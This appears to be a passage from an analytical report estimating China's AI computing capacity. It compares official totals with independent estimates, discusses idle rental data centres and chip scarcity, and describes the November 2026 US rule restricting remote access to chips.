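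Megawatts are also a poor guide to AI compute. *Huawei Horinger*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, profiles a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. Using satellite images of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of Huawei's chips, Epoch estimates that in August 2026 the campus had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 476 per megawatt. A building due in 2028, which will use a newer Huawei chip, should add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 274 per megawatt. Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks hold equipment, based on the reported occupancy of the surrounding development zone.

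At those two rates, GDS's 152 megawatts could power between 42,000 and 72,000 H100-equivalents if the tenant installs only AI chips.

The H100-equivalent is an imperfect measure of usable compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from April 2026, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. By this measure, the H20s bought by Chinese customers, about 1.5 million in total, equal only 224,000 H100s. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, but it moves data in and out of memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. A data centre full of H20s could therefore be more useful to a chatbot company than its H100-equivalent figure suggests.

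Official totals count 16-bit calculations, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. These are simpler than the calculations used for the Top500 supercomputer ranking and produce much higher figures (South China Morning Post, *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, 2026), so official totals should not be compared with Top500 figures. An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, so an official exaflop equals roughly 1,000 H100s. This assumes that officials do not use the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. If they do, the totals below shrink by up to half.

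### Official and independent totals

China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, Xie Cun of the industry ministry told a press conference. The state news agency Xinhua reported the figures in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). That capacity would equal about 2.6 million H100s. The ministry aims to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, almost four times as much, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

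The independent estimates are older, so they are best compared with the official total for the end of 2025. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts that total at 1.59 million petaflops, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents: 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled in and 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents and implies about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, for a total of nearly 1.9 million.

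The three totals are surprisingly close, given how much the independent ones rely on guesswork. Epoch's 90% range for smuggling alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The official series also has an odd jump. Growth of 146% to September 2026 implies a total of about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025, so capacity would have risen by half in the following three months. That increase is equivalent to about 540,000 H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the smuggled chips in the country. The figures come from two agencies, and part of the jump may reflect a wider count.

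Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%. The lowest figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers only compute that Chinese companies own. A later Epoch estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to work out where chips ended up.

| Estimate | What it counts | What it omits | China's share |
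|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners (April 2026) | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | Smuggled chips, smaller Chinese chipmakers, chips rented abroad | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports (October 2026) | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | Chips rented abroad | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk (April 2026) | Legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, plus those rented abroad | The smallest Chinese chipmakers; it does not deduct chips that have failed | About 14% |

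Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 6% of the world total it uses, 20 million H100-equivalents. Including smaller Chinese makers and smuggled chips raises the share to 9%, and adding chips rented abroad raises it to 14%.

ChinaTalk estimates the rented chips at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. They are the largest item in its count if Chinese-made chips are split by company, and also the least certain. They include clusters in South-East Asia that serve ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. None of them can fill a data hall in China, but they are part of the compute Chinese companies can use.

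Epoch's October figure for the United States is 72%. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch estimate of about 70% for the US and 15% for China. It also reports that the research organisation RAND thought the American lead in high-performance GPU clusters could be up to tenfold.

### From installed chips to usable compute

All these totals count chips at their rated speed, whether or not anyone uses them. Usable compute is smaller:

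Usable compute = chips installed × performance per chip × share in use × efficiency achieved

The share in use includes processors that customers rent and those that owners use themselves. Efficiency is the fraction of its theoretical speed that a running chip delivers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that rental centres hold 30% of China's AI chips and have 25% of them in use, while large companies hold the other 70% and use 90%. About 70% of the country's chips are then in use (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.705), even though three-quarters of those in rental centres are idle. If the chips in use run at 40% of their theoretical speed, the country gets about 28% of its rated total. American clusters also run below their theoretical speed, so this last step lowers both countries' figures.

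Filling every rental centre in this example would raise the share of chips in use from 70.5% to 93%, a gain of about a third. If rental centres held only 10% of the chips, the share in use would start at 83.5%, and filling the centres would raise it by less than a tenth. How much idle centres matter to the country therefore depends heavily on the share of its chips they hold.

Nobody has published how China's AI chips are divided between rental centres and large companies, a national rental rate, or the share of their own chips that large companies keep busy. The closest evidence is the insiders' estimate that 36Kr published in December 2024, but the market has changed since.

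### Idle centres as a reserve

An optimist could see the idle centres as spare capacity that the state can pool. If the invented shares applied to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, about 410,000 would be unused in rental centres. That is over 60% of Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025. If the state could use that idle capacity, China would gain a lot of compute without importing more chips.

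The government plans to have a national scheduling network by 2028. By the end of March 2026, its monitoring and dispatch platform covered 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million petaflops, or 73%, according to CGTN. More than 80% of the national total was in the eight computing hubs, so officials could focus their search for spare machines there. But a centre connected to the platform may already be full, or its owner may not want to share it. Wuxi's platform, for example, brought its connected centres little business.

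One obstacle to using idle capacity is the mix of chips, because a program written for Nvidia's software needs changes before it can run on a Huawei processor. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Although a scheduler can find a free machine in another province in seconds, the customer's engineers may need weeks to make their model work on it.

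Data rules can keep a bank's or hospital's records from leaving its own systems, however cheap the processors elsewhere are. Payment between provinces is also difficult. If a centre in Gansu runs a job for a company in Shanghai, someone has to decide how to divide the revenue and who pays for the electricity and the network. Local subsidies also discourage work across provinces, because a city that gives computing vouchers to its own firms has little reason to fund jobs for firms elsewhere.

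The idle chips may also deliver less than their ratings suggest. Domestic clusters reportedly produce 55 to 65% of the output of foreign ones. If that compares clusters with the same rated speed, and if all the idle chips in the example were Chinese-made, the reserve of 410,000 H100-equivalents would deliver the output of about 225,000 to 265,000 H100s. The idle centres hold both Chinese and foreign chips, including some of the H100s that investors rushed to buy in 2023. New capacity is more likely to use Chinese chips, since Epoch found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

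Even a working network between scattered data centres would not turn them into one large training cluster, especially if they use different chips and networking. Their idle capacity is therefore more plausibly useful for inference than for training, and inference is also where demand has grown.

The state also has a reason to fill western centres that has little to do with AI. China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a way to absorb surplus wind and solar power, according to Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie China. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grid operators often have to turn such power away. Idle processors use little electricity, so absorbing the surplus takes customers as well as buildings. The same goal could lead officials to approve more centres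 than customers want.

### Idle centres and scarce chips

A pessimist would say that the idle centres have the wrong chips in the wrong places, and are weak evidence of how many advanced processors China has. If so, China can have a surplus of data-centre capacity and a shortage of advanced processors at the same time. A start-up that needs 10,000 linked processors of the newest type has no use for a county centre with 500 older ones, and the centre's owner cannot exchange them for the newest type.

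There is good evidence that advanced chips are scarce. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the Chinese shortage will get worse because demand is growing exponentially. It also calculates that three million imported H200s, an advanced Nvidia chip, would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping US export controls, but Epoch's production estimates support its main point.

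Scarcity also shows in the size of individual sites. The Horinger campus is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

Chips and scale probably explain more of the idle capacity than distance from users does. The Horinger campus is in Inner Mongolia, far from most users, yet Epoch estimates that its capacity grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. GDS has also gone to the region to build training sites. Remote places can attract investment when they have large clusters and an owner with work to run on them.

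Chinese companies' foreign rentals support the same conclusion. If ChinaTalk is roughly right, these companies use about a million H100-equivalents abroad while some centres at home stand mostly unrented. Renting abroad gives them chips they cannot legally import, though they also have other reasons to do it, such as serving foreign users. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relays a forecast from the South China Morning Post that compute rented abroad would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

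### The November 2026 rule on remote access

That forecast appeared three weeks before the US government restricted such rentals. On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, said the new rule would stop companies from getting around chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second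 by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. 36Kr's modest example centre, with 1,024, would exceed it.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among networked sites. Centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American companies are exempt.

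Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until 2027.

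Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its releases to double if it loses access to foreign clusters. This is evidence that idle Chinese centres are a poor substitute, at least for developing large models, because otherwise Moonshot could rent them and keep to its schedule. It also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that delay over long distances probably prevents Chinese companies from using foreign clusters for large-scale training, since losing clusters that did only minor work would be unlikely to slow releases so much.

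The Business Times relies on unnamed people, who may want to influence policy in Washington or Beijing, and Moonshot is predicting what would happen if it lost all access. Some of the delay could be temporary, caused by moving its software to different chips. American companies have also made distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) harder, which had already delayed Z.AI's model before the rule. Many centres that were idle in 2024 may also have found customers since, as Wuhu's had by June 2026. In that case, Moonshot would have trouble more because those centres were already in use than because of the quality of their chips.

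### The gap in spending

Goldman Sachs estimates that the largest American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese technology companies on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma cites this estimate, which roughly matches Carnegie's own. He suggests that Chinese companies may have spent less because they rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own, but says the question "likely requires further investigation".

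If he is right, China's largest technology companies were already renting state-backed capacity while some centres sat unrented. This is possible because state-backed capacity includes that of the big telecom carriers as well as struggling local projects. But the China Academy's criticism of centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms would be hard to explain if the technology companies depended on those centres.

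Epoch's ownership figures also cast doubt on Ma's claim about state-backed centres. By Epoch's count, all mainland Chinese buyers, including state-owned ones, hold just over 5% of the world's AI compute, against 71% for the five largest American companies, a gap of about fourteen to one. Counting every chip in China, including smuggled ones, narrows the gap to about seven or eight to one. If state-backed centres were as important as Ma suggests, the gap in compute should be much smaller than the gap in the companies' own spending. Comparing compute with spending is rough, because Epoch adds up several years of purchases and smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price.

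Foreign rentals may explain as much of the spending gap as state-backed centres do. When a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia, it records a running cost, while the cluster's owner records the investment. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips rented abroad is about as large as the entire stock Epoch attributes to Chinese owners. Similarly, a tenant that leases halls from GDS doesn't record the cost of the buildings, although it still has to buy the chips. Export controls also limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, however much they are willing to spend.
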